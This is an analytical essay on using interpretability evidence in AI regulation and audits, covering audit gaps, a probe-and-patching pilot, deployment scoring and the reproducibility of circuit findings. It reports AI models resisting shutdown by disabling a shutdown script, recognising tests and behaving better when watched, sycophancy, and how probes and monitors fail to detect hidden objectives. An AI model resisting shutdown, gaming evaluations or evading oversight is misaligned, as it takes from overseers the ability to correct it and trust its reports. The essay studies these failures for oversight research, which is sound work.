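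Seth and Sankarapu define the "audit gap" for a law or policy as the difference between the access implicitly required by the evidence it accepts and the access outside evaluators can routinely get. They reviewed 21 laws and policies, recording what each one calls for, what would have to be true of the model for that request to make sense, what evidence it accepts, and what access that evidence requires. They rated a law or policy green if outsiders already have enough access, amber if a secure access arrangement could close the gap, and red if it would take access that evaluators do not yet have at scale. They rated three red, 16 amber, and one (Singapore's AI Verify testing scheme) between green and amber. The remaining one, a UN resolution, has no rating.

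Much of this rests on judgement. Two of the three red ratings go to laws in force, the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and California's SB 53. The third goes to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. Seth and Sankarapu record SB 53 as assuming only behavioural tests and documents, but they rate it red because they take its risk assessments to imply claims such as "no hidden objectives". A developer could comply with the statute without making such claims. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer can comply while the gap remains, and that many such rules may deliberately check whether a company followed a sound process because nobody can verify the outcome.

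The access levels also involve judgement. Seth and Sankarapu place documents on a single ladder between behavioural and grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues, whose scheme they adapt, treat them as a separate category. They checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary text, and those four did not include the AI Act's red row. They list the EU Code of Practice as assuming behavioural access, although its appendices mention activations and gradients. Their estimate of what evaluators can get comes from agreements made in 2024 and 2025, before the embedded assessors of late 2026. When they changed five disputed ratings to test the result, a gap remained for at least 17 instruments. The test did not vary their reading of what each instrument requires, so I would treat the inventory as a reasoned interpretation of the rules rather than a measurement.

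Seth and Sankarapu work at Lexsi Labs, which researches interpretability and alignment. SiliconIndia's *Aurionpro's Arya.ai Unveils AryaXAI to Enhance AI Transparency and Safety* names Sankarapu as chief executive of Arya.ai, whose AryaXAI product includes explanation methods and tools meant to simplify audits. Rules that call for internal evidence could create customers for such products. This is a reason to look closely at the ratings, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

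### The pilot

Seth and Sankarapu do not ask for a legal mandate. They want evaluators who already test models before release, by voluntary agreement, to add three classes of mechanistic evidence. Suppose a developer claims that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. It would supply:

- a linear probe that predicts from the activations whether a prompt asks for such help;
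- an activation-patching result that identifies components without which the model refuses much less often;
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to show that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during that training.

An independent verifier would rerun all three in a secure enclave, hardware that runs the analysis without revealing the model's weights. The parties would fix the computing budget in advance, for example at one day on a single H100 chip. The probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95, meaning it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one at least 95 per cent of the time. Removing the components would have to shift the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations. The verifier would publish the outcome even if the evidence did not reproduce.

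The probes and smaller patching experiments look feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but Seth and Sankarapu call full patching on models above about 405 billion parameters "aspirational". The before-and-after comparison also requires the model from before safety training, which developers may not want to share.

A larger limitation is that the pilot accepts only claims that a verifier can score on held-out examples, such as "the model refuses these requests". A verifier can't score "the model has no hidden objective" this way, because nobody has a list of prompts for which the right answer is known. The pilot could usefully show whether outsiders can reproduce internal evidence, but it would do this for a claim about refusals, where behavioural tests are already fairly useful. It would not test claims that something is absent from a model, which were the reason for the pilot.

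### Proposals to fund or require interpretability

Other supporters of internal evidence have focused on money and disclosure. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy fellow's memo for the Federation of American Scientists, recommends that the US government fund basic research, sign research agreements under which companies and interpretability groups look for and fix security weaknesses, and prefer interpretable systems when agencies buy AI for high-stakes work. An agency could apply that preference by counting poor understanding of a system as part of its cost.

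ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation) also wants public research funding and suggests tax credits or purchasing preferences. It would place AI experts across government agencies and have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation design a standard form for companies to report what they understand about their models' internals. It does not expect full understanding of the most advanced models, and wants overseers to combine partial evidence from several sources.

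Research funding and a standard form seem sensible even if the methods improve slowly. A purchasing preference is riskier, because an agency would have to rank models by how well their makers understand them, and the memo concedes that such a ranking is currently difficult to define. A supplier could rank well by submitting thousands of untested feature labels. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025), which two of the pilot's designers co-wrote, had already raised this danger. It proposed that private auditors, certifiers and insurers build on mechanistic evidence, and warned that "explanation theater", a compelling account that fails under scrutiny, could give them false confidence.

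Sharkey and colleagues write that interpretability could also help evaluators check that a model is not deliberately underperforming, help companies detect and investigate incidents that they must report under the AI Act, and, more speculatively, help verify compliance with regulation or a treaty. They also give an example of a company using the field's progress to lobby against AI regulation. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told a UK parliamentary committee that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, a claim that Sharkey and colleagues call false.

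### Whether an internal search can show absence

The argument against relying on tests also applies to probes. A probe reduces an activation to a single score. If the activation has 5,000 numbers, it can change in 4,999 independent directions without changing the score. Two quite different internal states can therefore get the same score, just as two different assistants looked identical in the refund tests. Mahran makes the general point that a probe can establish that a model draws a distinction, but can establish that the distinction is absent only if the probe preserves all the information in the activation. Useful probes discard nearly all of that information, which is why people can interpret their output.

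Donnelly and colleagues tested whether internal methods could detect evaluation awareness. They fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it treated a prompt as a test, and not to mention testing in its written reasoning. The sign gave them a label for each prompt, showing whether the model had recognized it as a test. They then tried to recover this label from the model's activations with ten linear probes, 22 readouts from a tool that translates activations into likely words, and a second model trained to answer questions about activations. None recovered the label reliably or beat chance consistently.

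The setting was easy in some respects because the model relied on obvious cues. With a system prompt that reminded it of the rule, it marked nearly all the questions from a standard multiple-choice exam but only 5 per cent of those from a benchmark of harmful requests. But Donnelly and colleagues built the tools on the original model and applied them to the fine-tuned one, which made the task harder and may account for some of the failures. The result is still a problem for the view that internal evidence is necessary. Evaluation awareness is the main reason for distrusting clean test records, and an auditor could not have used these tools to identify which records to distrust. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), a paper that favours practical uses of the field, describes the problem of making credible claims about the absence of dangerous mechanisms as "largely unsolved", even for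 models whose weights anyone can download.

White-box access is valuable even if failing to find a hidden objective does little to show that none exists. An auditor with this access can run every black-box test and others besides, and some experiments have found that internal tools help auditors uncover hidden objectives.

Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their proposal is that it would replace one kind of fragile assurance with another. They reply that they want a voluntary pilot because the methods are immature, and that agreement among three lines of evidence (a probe, a before-and-after comparison and patching) is harder to fake than any one result. The three lines are less independent than this reply implies. The before-and-after comparison may track the direction that the probe found. If the probe detected the topic of the prompts instead of the model's recognition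 of a harmful request, the comparison could repeat the mistake, leaving only the patching result as a separate check.

They say they would substantially revise their position if, over the next two or three years, behavioural evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without internal evidence, the three classes of evidence proved no better than well-designed behavioural tests at separating aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones, or oversight bodies came to accept evidence of sound process as sufficient for absence claims. If the pilot cannot make mechanistic evidence reproducible enough, they would have governments ask developers to substantiate narrower claims.

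## The case for treating internal evidence as secondary

Overseers often have to approve or refuse a system before anyone can show that it has no hidden objective. Some researchers think internal evidence should be secondary in that decision. One argument is that approval should depend on how an organisation will use and supervise the system. Another is that a finding about a model's internals will rarely persuade outsiders to act until someone uses it to produce behaviour they can see for themselves.

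### Explaining a model and approving a use

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) accept that mechanistic evidence is relevant to deployment decisions, a view they call the open-box principle. The fallacy, in their terms, is to make such evidence the decisive test. They argue that an explanation of the mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for approval.

Internal evidence is unnecessary when people can check the outputs without it. If a proof checker accepts a mathematical proof, nobody needs to know how the model found it. Internal evidence is also insufficient for approving a system, because it leaves most of the necessary questions unanswered. Even if researchers had worked out every step by which a customer-service assistant decides on refunds, an auditor would still need to know whether the shop also planned to use it for injury complaints, who would be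 responsible for a wrong refusal, how a customer could appeal, and what would make the shop switch the assistant off.

What a model is used for matters partly because its ability can drop sharply between similar tasks. Konrad and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex managerial problem correctly. The consultants used GPT-4, which is much weaker than current models, so the experiment is poor evidence of where the drops are now. But it suggests that approving a model for all uses at once is too coarse a decision.

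Konrad and colleagues compare overseeing AI systems to licensing surgeons. A medical board relies on a surgeon's exams, supervised practice, results and liability for malpractice, and on its own power to withdraw her licence. The exams may cover the mechanisms of disease, but nobody examines how she makes judgements, and the board does not need to know. Requiring a mechanistic explanation from every AI system would therefore be "a different standard" from the usual one, rather than a stricter version of it.

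Explaining a model's behaviour and approving its use are separate questions, but the explanation can affect the approval. A bank that learns its credit model mistakes newsagents for betting shops has a reason to limit what the model decides. Konrad and colleagues accept this and count mechanistic evidence as one of four kinds, alongside behavioural tests, independent review, and input from experts and affected people. They object only to requiring it before every approval. They add that understanding a fault doesn't guarantee a fix, citing a clinical model that represented hazards internally but missed them in its answers.

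### Scoring one deployment

In place of an explanation, Konrad and colleagues would require a six-part report on each deployment, called Verification Coverage. An assessor gives each component $v_i(d)$ of a deployment $d$ a 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and a 0 otherwise. The weakest component then sets the result:

$$VC_{\min}(d) = \min_i v_i(d)$$

A single zero blocks approval. Six ones allow an institution to consider the deployment but do not oblige it to say yes. Here is how a shop's refund assistant might score, with invented details:

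| Component | What the shop can show | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | 97 per cent of logged conversations are about refunds, the declared use | 1 |
| Verifier strength | Staff can check any decision against the order record and the refund policy | 1 |
| Monitoring maturity | The shop counts complaints, but has no statistical plan for detecting a rise in wrong refusals | 0 |
| Accountability clarity | The head of customer service is responsible by name | 1 |
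| Contestability | Refused customers get a reason and can appeal to a person, and the shop records how long appeals take and how they end | 1 |
| Revocation readiness | A named manager must switch the assistant off within a day if more than 2 per cent of refusals are wrong | 1 |

The average is 0.83, but the minimum is 0, so the shop can't go ahead. A complete account of the model's circuits would not change that, but a plan to check a random sample of refusals every week probably would. The example shows why Konrad and colleagues don't let a high score on one component make up for a low score on another. The shop has promised to switch the assistant off when wrong refusals pass 2 per cent, but without monitoring it would not know when that happened.

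The outcome depends heavily on how the assessor interprets "sufficiently". Konrad and colleagues suggest measuring domain coverage by the share of queries that fall within the declared use, but they set no threshold, so one assessor might pass the shop at 97 per cent and another might fail it.

They also rated five areas of regulation high, medium or low on each of the six components, as an illustration rather than a measurement. They rated credit high on reasons and appeals but low on monitoring, and criminal justice low on four of the components. They rated medicine high on three but low on monitoring, because a review of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration found that only 62 had documents that included a prospective study of performance after release.

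This complicates the comparison with surgeons, which relies on institutions having long managed experts whose reasoning they couldn't inspect. The weakest-component rule, applied strictly, would have blocked most of those 692 devices. Konrad and colleagues reasonably regard the missing studies as a gap to repair, but that means they too would require more than regulators now do. The extra work would go into monitoring instead of interpretability.

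### Internal findings as leads

Some interpretability researchers have also become less hopeful about fully explaining models. In December 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) call the new approach "pragmatic interpretability". The team picks a safety problem, finds a measurable task on a current model that stands in for it (a proxy task), and tries the simplest methods first, whether or not they involve the model's internals.

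Part of the reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which it studied for much of 2024. For months the team measured how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations, but learned little about whether they were useful. When it switched to practical tasks, it found that they were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses. Nanda reports in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that they did worse than simpler tools, such as linear probes, at detecting or changing a concept that researchers had already chosen.

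Nanda and colleagues also want researchers to check their insights in terms that are not purely about interpretability. For example, they consider it weak evidence that a feature is causally meaningful and seems to represent test recognition. They prefer evidence that steering with a vector built from test-related prompts makes the model blackmail people more often. An auditor can understand this second finding without knowing what a feature is.

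Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct its developers did not intend, had fallen to 0 per cent, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt suggesting a test and on one suggesting a real user, then subtracted that difference, called a steering vector, while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8 per cent. The researchers had changed the model's internals, but they measured the effect on its behaviour. Nanda and colleagues note that subtracting the vector could itself have caused some misbehaviour, though they doubt that it did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the related risk that a steering vector which works on a test set may corrupt the model on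 different inputs.

In another case the team explained a model's behaviour without internal tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a simulated computer terminal, where it learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt stated that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. Nanda and colleagues say they no longer think internal methods are inherently more rigorous. Confusion may not explain resistance in other models, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

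A proxy task can also mislead. Seth and Sankarapu list the appeal of tractable proxies among the pressures that reward surface-level behavioural evidence. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get an excellent score and still miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy differs from the real goal, and to replace it when it stops tracking that goal.

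Not everyone agrees with the change of direction. *The endgame for mechanistic interpretability* (2026) contrasts it with the view of Leo Gao, who defends the search for circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. He argues that deeper understanding should carry over when models change. If he is right, an auditor might not have to start again with each new version. Nanda and colleagues don't rule this out, but consider it one bet among several.

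*To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025), by the AI safety group Redwood Research, is about what persuades outsiders. It argues that evidence probably has to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand if it is to justify expensive action. For example, a deception probe might fire more often when a model gets a fake opportunity to escape, but the model does nothing wrong. Redwood Research doubts that this would persuade a company to withdraw the model, even if strong theory and experiments supported the probe. The essay presents this as a judgement about how people react and offers no experiment to support it.

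On this view, an internal finding is often most useful for showing where to look. Suppose an analyst notices that a feature labelled "discouraging a claim" fires in 3 per cent of the refund assistant's real conversations. She reads those conversations and sees that many of the customers said they didn't know the refund policy. She then writes 500 pairs of messages that differ only in whether the customer makes that remark. The assistant refuses 4 per cent of valid claims without the remark and 30 per cent with it. The auditor can rerun the pairs with black-box access and doesn't need to trust the feature or its label.

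The analyst should also report how she found the messages. Redwood Research warns that enough searching may make any model look misaligned. A refusal that follows an ordinary remark from a customer is much more worrying than one that needed a strange prompt selected from a million attempts.

### Rare harms and hidden failures

The comparison with surgeons works best when people can see bad outcomes and recover from them. If a surgeon's patients do unusually badly, the hospital can notice and stop her from operating. But a model may serve millions of people at once, and some harms would be too serious to learn from after the fact.

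Monitoring gives weak assurance about rare harms. If a harm has not occurred in $n$ similar, independent conversations, the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate is about $3/n$. After a million clean conversations, the rate could still be as high as 3 in a million, or 30 cases a year for an assistant that handles ten million conversations annually. A shop could correct 30 wrong refusals, but even one case of serious help with a biological weapon would be too many.

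Konrad and colleagues have a partial reply. If there is no plausible way to check a deployment's outputs, it scores zero for verifier strength and cannot go ahead, although a named person could still use the system as an aid. This works for obviously dangerous uses, but less well for the refund assistant, whose ordinary outputs are easy to check, if the underlying model could also do something catastrophic unrelated to refunds. Konrad and colleagues leave such residual risks to the judgement of the responsible institution. A flaw in a shared model would also be present in every product built on it, and approving each use separately doesn't remove it.

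*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) makes a more general objection. It studies the AI equivalent of defeat devices, the software that makes a car engine run cleaner during an emissions test, and concludes that intervention is currently feasible only before deployment. If so, revoking approval after monitoring a deployed system would come too late. This is too strong for models that a company runs on its own servers. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users found it sycophantic. The objection is more convincing for models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

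Monitoring also has an advantage over tests before release, because it covers real use. If an assistant were honest only in tests, the shop would be collecting evidence while the assistant cheated real customers. Appeal figures might not reveal the problem, because customers who have been talked out of valid claims may never appeal. A random sample of real conversations would be more likely to reveal it, especially if staff chose the sample afterwards, when the assistant could no longer adjust its behaviour. Some customers would still lose money before anyone noticed.

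Konrad and colleagues accept that inspecting the model is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive internal objectives, and they call mechanistic evidence "necessary where it is the uniquely reliable signal". They deny only that this makes such evidence a universal requirement. They therefore disagree with Seth and Sankarapu less than it first appears, since both groups would use internal evidence for claims about hidden objectives. Yet none of the six components specifically measures whether anyone has inspected the model's internals, so a deployment could score one on all six without the evidence that Konrad and colleagues consider necessary in such cases.

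Requiring behavioural evidence leaves a similar gap, because the most important internal finding may have no outward sign. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, in which natural-language readouts indicated that the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods, including changes to the prompts. An auditor who relied only on what the model said would have missed them.

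Such cases may become more common. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has also moved from seeking a full account of mechanisms to work that could improve safety within 18 months. One of his reasons is that outputs and written reasoning may become less useful for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The Gemini shutdown case was easy to resolve because the model's confusion was plain in its chain of thought. If the model had written down less of its reasoning, the investigation might have had to start from activations.

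Redwood Research does not claim that findings without a behavioural counterpart are false or useless. A company's staff could believe them and supervise the model more closely, or use the detector to study ways of removing the problem. Redwood also accepts that its argument implies that if an AI's harmful actions become too subtle for people to understand even with help, the AI could get away with them without leaving evidence that persuades anyone.

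One of its suggestions could help an overseer in that position. A company could commit in advance, perhaps through a binding contract, to a specific response to a particular internal finding. For example, it might agree with a regulator to delay release for a month of further tests if a particular probe fires on more than 5 per cent of a fixed set of fake escape opportunities. Both sides would then have to look at the probe's error rates and decide how far to trust it before either knew the result.

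## The case for proving the methods reliable first

A company might agree to delay a release if a probe fires on more than 5 per cent of test cases. That agreement would be hard to apply if the company's analyst trained a probe that fired on 3 per cent of the cases and the regulator's analyst trained one that fired on 12 per cent. Some researchers therefore want proof that the methods are reliable before anyone uses them for oversight. They consider a finding about a model's internals fit for this use only if a second competent analyst, given the same model and question, would report the same thing.

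Lan and colleagues start from a case that failed this test. Two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. In 2025 a third paper brought both accounts under one framework. Each turned out to be partly right, but their experimental methods differed too much for a direct comparison. An auditor who had read only the 2023 paper would have had no reason to doubt it, and once the 2024 paper came out, she would have had reason to doubt both but no way to choose between them.

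Peer reviewers mostly check whether one analysis is sound. They rarely find out whether another reasonable analysis would have reached a different conclusion. Even small choices can change the result. For example, the components that look most important can change when a researcher measures a model's output by its probabilities instead of the raw scores behind them. Lan and colleagues want a public platform for replications, negative results and criticism too small for a paper. The field could gradually use it to develop guidelines for auditing findings. They warn that nobody should trust such a system until people have tested it in practice, so it would not help an auditor who has to decide this year.

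### One behaviour, 15,840 analyses

Lan and colleagues do not estimate how often competent analysts would disagree. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tried to measure this for circuits, on the principle that "an audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion."

The model was GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the task was indirect object identification. Given "Anna and Ben went to the bakery, and Ben gave a cake to", the model should continue with "Anna". Researchers have studied this task for years and published many ways to search for the circuit that performs it. A search goes through the 32,491 connections between the model's components and keeps the ones that seem to matter for the task.

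The analyst has to make seven choices, such as how to judge whether a circuit reproduces the behaviour. Mahale took all the options from published work. Before the main run, Mahale fixed the plan and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. The plan had 18,480 combinations of options, called specifications. One way of scoring connections crashed every time because of an error in the software library, which left 15,840 specifications. No circuit met the acceptance threshold in 8,279 of those, and the other 7,561 gave a result.

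Mahale then wrote a program to turn each circuit into the kind of statement a developer might put in the technical file under Annex IV of the EU's AI Act. The main version says whether the circuit lies mostly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed, depending on how many components it involves. The program always produces the same statement for the same circuit. A language model might have written more natural text, but it would have added variation.

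The flip rate $F$ measures disagreement. If someone picks two specifications at random, it is the chance that their statements differ:

$$F = 1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N} \cdot \frac{n_c - 1}{N - 1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of specifications that gave a statement and $n_c$ is the number that gave statement $c$. The modal share $\pi^*$ is the share that gave the most common statement:

$$\pi^* = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

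If six of ten analysts report "early layers" and four report "late layers", the modal share is 60 per cent. The flip rate is 53 per cent, because 24 of the 45 pairs of analysts disagree.

For GPT-2 small the flip rate was 73.2 per cent. The most common statement, at 41.1 per cent, was that the circuit was distributed and mostly in early layers. The second most common, at 28.5 per cent, was that it was sparse and mostly in late layers. A developer could file the first statement, and an authority's analyst using the same tool on the same model could arrive at the second.

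Making everyone follow the same rule for one of the seven choices would help less than one might hope:

| Choice | Options run | Flip rate if everyone chooses the same option |
|---|---|---|
| How to judge whether a circuit accounts for the behaviour (evaluation metric) | 4 | 59.4% |
| What to put in place of a removed signal (ablation) | 7 | 70.1% |
| Which quantity the search uses to score connections | 6 | 70.2% |
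| How good a circuit's score must be | 3 | 70.7% |
| How to alter prompts for the comparison runs (corruption) | 4 | 70.9% |
| Which version of the prompts to use | 2 | 72.3% |
| Which sample of prompts to draw | 5 | 73.1% |

A standards body could easily standardise the wrong choice if it looked only at what affects circuit size. The evaluation metric has the largest effect on the statements but hardly any on size. The combination of ablation and corruption methods accounts for 78.8 per cent of the variation in size, but holding the ablation method constant lowers the flip rate by only three percentage points.

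### When a finding is fit to file

Mahale proposes a rule for such files. A finding is "filable" at tolerance $\alpha$ if

$$\pi^* \geq 1 - \alpha$$

Mahale's loosest tolerance, 20 per cent, requires at least 80 per cent of specifications to give the same statement. For the circuit finding, 41.1 per cent did. Simpler statements also failed. The simplest, meant for a person affected by a decision, had only two versions, and 72.9 per cent of specifications gave the more common one.

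To use the rule, a developer would list the options a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publish the program that turns circuits into statements. The developer would then report the modal share, the flip rate, and how many analyses gave no result under each option. The regulator would not have to decide which option was correct.

That would suit a regulator without specialists, but the rule measures agreement rather than truth. Options that share a flaw could agree on a wrong answer and pass. If one method is much better than the rest, its correct answer could fail. The result also depends on who draws up the list of options, since a developer could leave out ones that disagree and a critic could add poor ones. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a paper on how analytic choices affect results, cites a criticism by Del Giudice and Gangestad that most studies of this kind don't justify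 the alternatives they include. Mahale justifies each option on the grounds that it comes from published work, which is a fairly low standard.

A grid of settings also only approximates a group of analysts. Real teams might agree more often than the grid does, because most would keep the software's default settings. They might also disagree for reasons that no list of settings captures. *ForkSCOPE* describes a 2022 study by Breznau and colleagues of how researchers' analyses differ. In that study, the differences that the organisers could identify explained 2.6 per cent of the variance, and 95.2 per cent remained unexplained.

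The rule should also apply to behavioural tests, because their scores depend on the choice of prompts and scoring method too. An authority that demanded a modal share only for internal evidence would be applying a double standard.

### How much of the disagreement is real

Much of the 73.2 per cent comes from differences in circuit size. A third of the specifications that gave a result produced circuits of 10 connections, and more than a quarter produced circuits of 10,000. Circuits of such different sizes will usually get different statements, even if the large one contains the small one. Size also affects Mahale's finding that the median pair of circuits shares only 4 per cent of its connections. A 10-connection circuit inside a 10,000-connection circuit would score 0.1 per cent on that measure.

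To remove this effect, Mahale dropped size from the statement, leaving only the layers, and compared circuits of equal size. The flip rate fell to 27.1 per cent, still above the 20 per cent limit in the original plan. This figure is more useful to an auditor than 73.2 per cent, but the largest circuits make it misleadingly low. All circuits of 5,000 or more connections got the same statement, and so did random sets of connections of that size, because a set that large touches every component in the model. These matching statements are therefore no evidence that the method works. On Mahale's figures, circuits of up to 2,000 connections get different statements from others of the same size about 45 per cent of the time.

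The smallest circuits distort the result in the other direction. Accuracy on the task rose with circuit size, from 51 to 95 per cent. If the test is which of two names the circuit prefers, 51 per cent is little better than guessing, and a careful analyst would not offer such a circuit as an explanation. These circuits may have got through partly because of comprehensiveness, a metric of how much damage removing a circuit does. Thirteen of 3,960 specifications failed on comprehensiveness, while 3,083 failed on sufficiency, which measures how well a circuit works alone. Comprehensiveness was meant to account for a quarter of the results but accounted for 52 per cent.

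The disagreement would matter less if the circuits did the same job in different locations. Mahale checked whether they did by comparing which examples each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60 per cent of examples, but two unrelated circuits with the same accuracies would agree about as often. The pairs scored 0.015 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so by this measure the circuits were not interchangeable.

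Even so, the circuits found by the searches had a flip rate of 27.5 per cent for the full statement, compared with 42.3 per cent for randomly chosen sets of connections of equal size. Mahale concludes that circuit evidence carries information but is too unstable to file.

The study covers one small, old model and one task. Larger models have more components, and Mahale does not predict whether that would raise or lower the flip rate. The statements are also open to question, because an authority that asks for a system's general logic wants to know what a circuit does, while Mahale's main statement covers only where the circuit is and how big it is. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160m, which has a different architecture, but no results appear to have come out by early December 2026.

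### Several correct explanations

Two analysts can disagree without either making a mistake. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could list and check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

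Méloux and colleagues tried both of the main strategies for explaining a network. In the first, they looked for circuits and then interpreted them. Many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. In the second, they started from candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. They tested each match by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking that the outputs still agreed. They tested only two algorithms on the XOR network, and each matched perfectly in more than one place.

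More data would not have settled which explanation was right, because the competing explanations already had perfect scores. Researchers cannot list every candidate explanation in a large language model, so nobody knows how many equally good alternatives a typical circuit finding has.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether explanations need to be unique. A shop could use either of two accounts of its refund assistant if both correctly predicted what the assistant would do. But suppose one account is that the assistant refuses claims on old orders, and the other is that it refuses claims without an order number. If the old orders in the test set were the only ones without a number, both accounts would fit perfectly, but they would give opposite predictions for an old order with a number. An auditor who received only one account would not know that this case needed testing.

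### Structure in random networks

Some findings would be the same even if the model had learned nothing. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so some were positive by chance.

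*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks with random weights. For its own demonstration, researchers ran 300 film-review sentences through a randomised copy of BERT, an early Google language model. A probe on the activations still predicted, better than chance, whether a sentence was positive or negative. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations depended on the words it received, so a probe could learn to separate "dull" from "brilliant". Other researchers have found seemingly meaningful sparse-autoencoder features in random networks, and have matched whole algorithms to such networks.

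Analysts can guard against this kind of error with little effort by repeating the measurement on copies of the network with randomised weights, which gives a null baseline. Suppose a deception probe is 90 per cent accurate on a developer's model. If it reaches only 55 per cent on the random copies, most of its success reflects something the model learned, whereas a score of 85 per cent would mean that most of its success comes from differences in the text. Twenty random copies are enough for a basic significance test, because if training had made no difference, the probe would score higher on the real model than on all twenty copies only about one time in 21.

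A baseline doesn't help when several explanations fit equally well, and the remedy then depends on the method. Many different probes can fit the same data, so researchers can reduce the ambiguity by allowing only simple ones. Interventions are harder to interpret when a network has several pathways that each produce the behaviour. Removing one may change nothing because another takes over, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the first was irrelevant. More targeted interventions may separate the pathways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers who cannot settle on one explanation report all those that remain. A developer might then write in its file that the evidence fits either of two circuits, so that an authority would at least know what to ask next.

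Some researchers judge a method by its usefulness on practical tasks, as the Google DeepMind team now does. The paper shares their aim but argues that a practical benchmark without a baseline can also produce spurious findings. It exempts exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses rather than testing them. An analyst therefore doesn't need a null baseline to use a feature for choosing which refund conversations to read, but a developer needs one to cite the same feature as evidence.

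### A repeatable result with the wrong interpretation

Two analysts can get the same measurement and both misinterpret it. Researchers often assign a role to an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, because removing the head damages a behaviour, a classifier can read relevant information from its activation, and restoring the activation repairs the damage. Quirke (2026) added a harder test in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*. If a head holds the instruction to add, copying its activation from an addition question into a subtraction question should make the model add.

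Quirke, who also worked on Lan and colleagues' paper, tried this with questions about clock times in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. Removing five attention heads made the right answer about 6.5 times less probable, compared with at most 1.6 times less probable for other kinds of question. Restoring the leading head's activation over the prompt reversed 82 per cent of the damage. Many researchers would conclude from this that the head helps the model choose which calculation to do.

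Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition question into a subtraction question, and the addition question's answer became about 3.4 times as probable. As a control, Quirke copied the activation from a question that asked for the same calculation as the target, and that question's answer became about 3.8 times as probable. The head was carrying general context from one question to the other, and there was no sign of a specific instruction to add. Without the control, the first result would have looked like a success.

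No head that Quirke put through the transfer test passed it. The full test with matched controls covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of three models and five kinds of task, and all the models were small by current standards. The test could also have missed a real effect. When Quirke used the same kind of intervention to add a known task signal to a prompt that left the task open, the success rate rose from 27 to 80 per cent, but the signal had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. The results therefore don't show that these models lack a transferable instruction.

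A second analyst would probably reproduce the removal result for the clock-time heads, and Mahale's rule would count that as agreement. Seth and Sankarapu's proposed pilot has the same weakness. It would verify that removing certain components makes a model refuse less often, which shows that the components matter but not what they do.

### Whether neurons are easier to read

Late in 2026 several researchers argued that models are easier to interpret than most of the field had assumed. Their work concerns neurons, the individual units in a model's MLP layers. Researchers had largely abandoned neurons for sparse autoencoders because a single neuron often fires on things that seem unrelated. But autoencoders added another source of disagreement, since two analysts can train different ones on the same model, while its neurons are the same for everyone.

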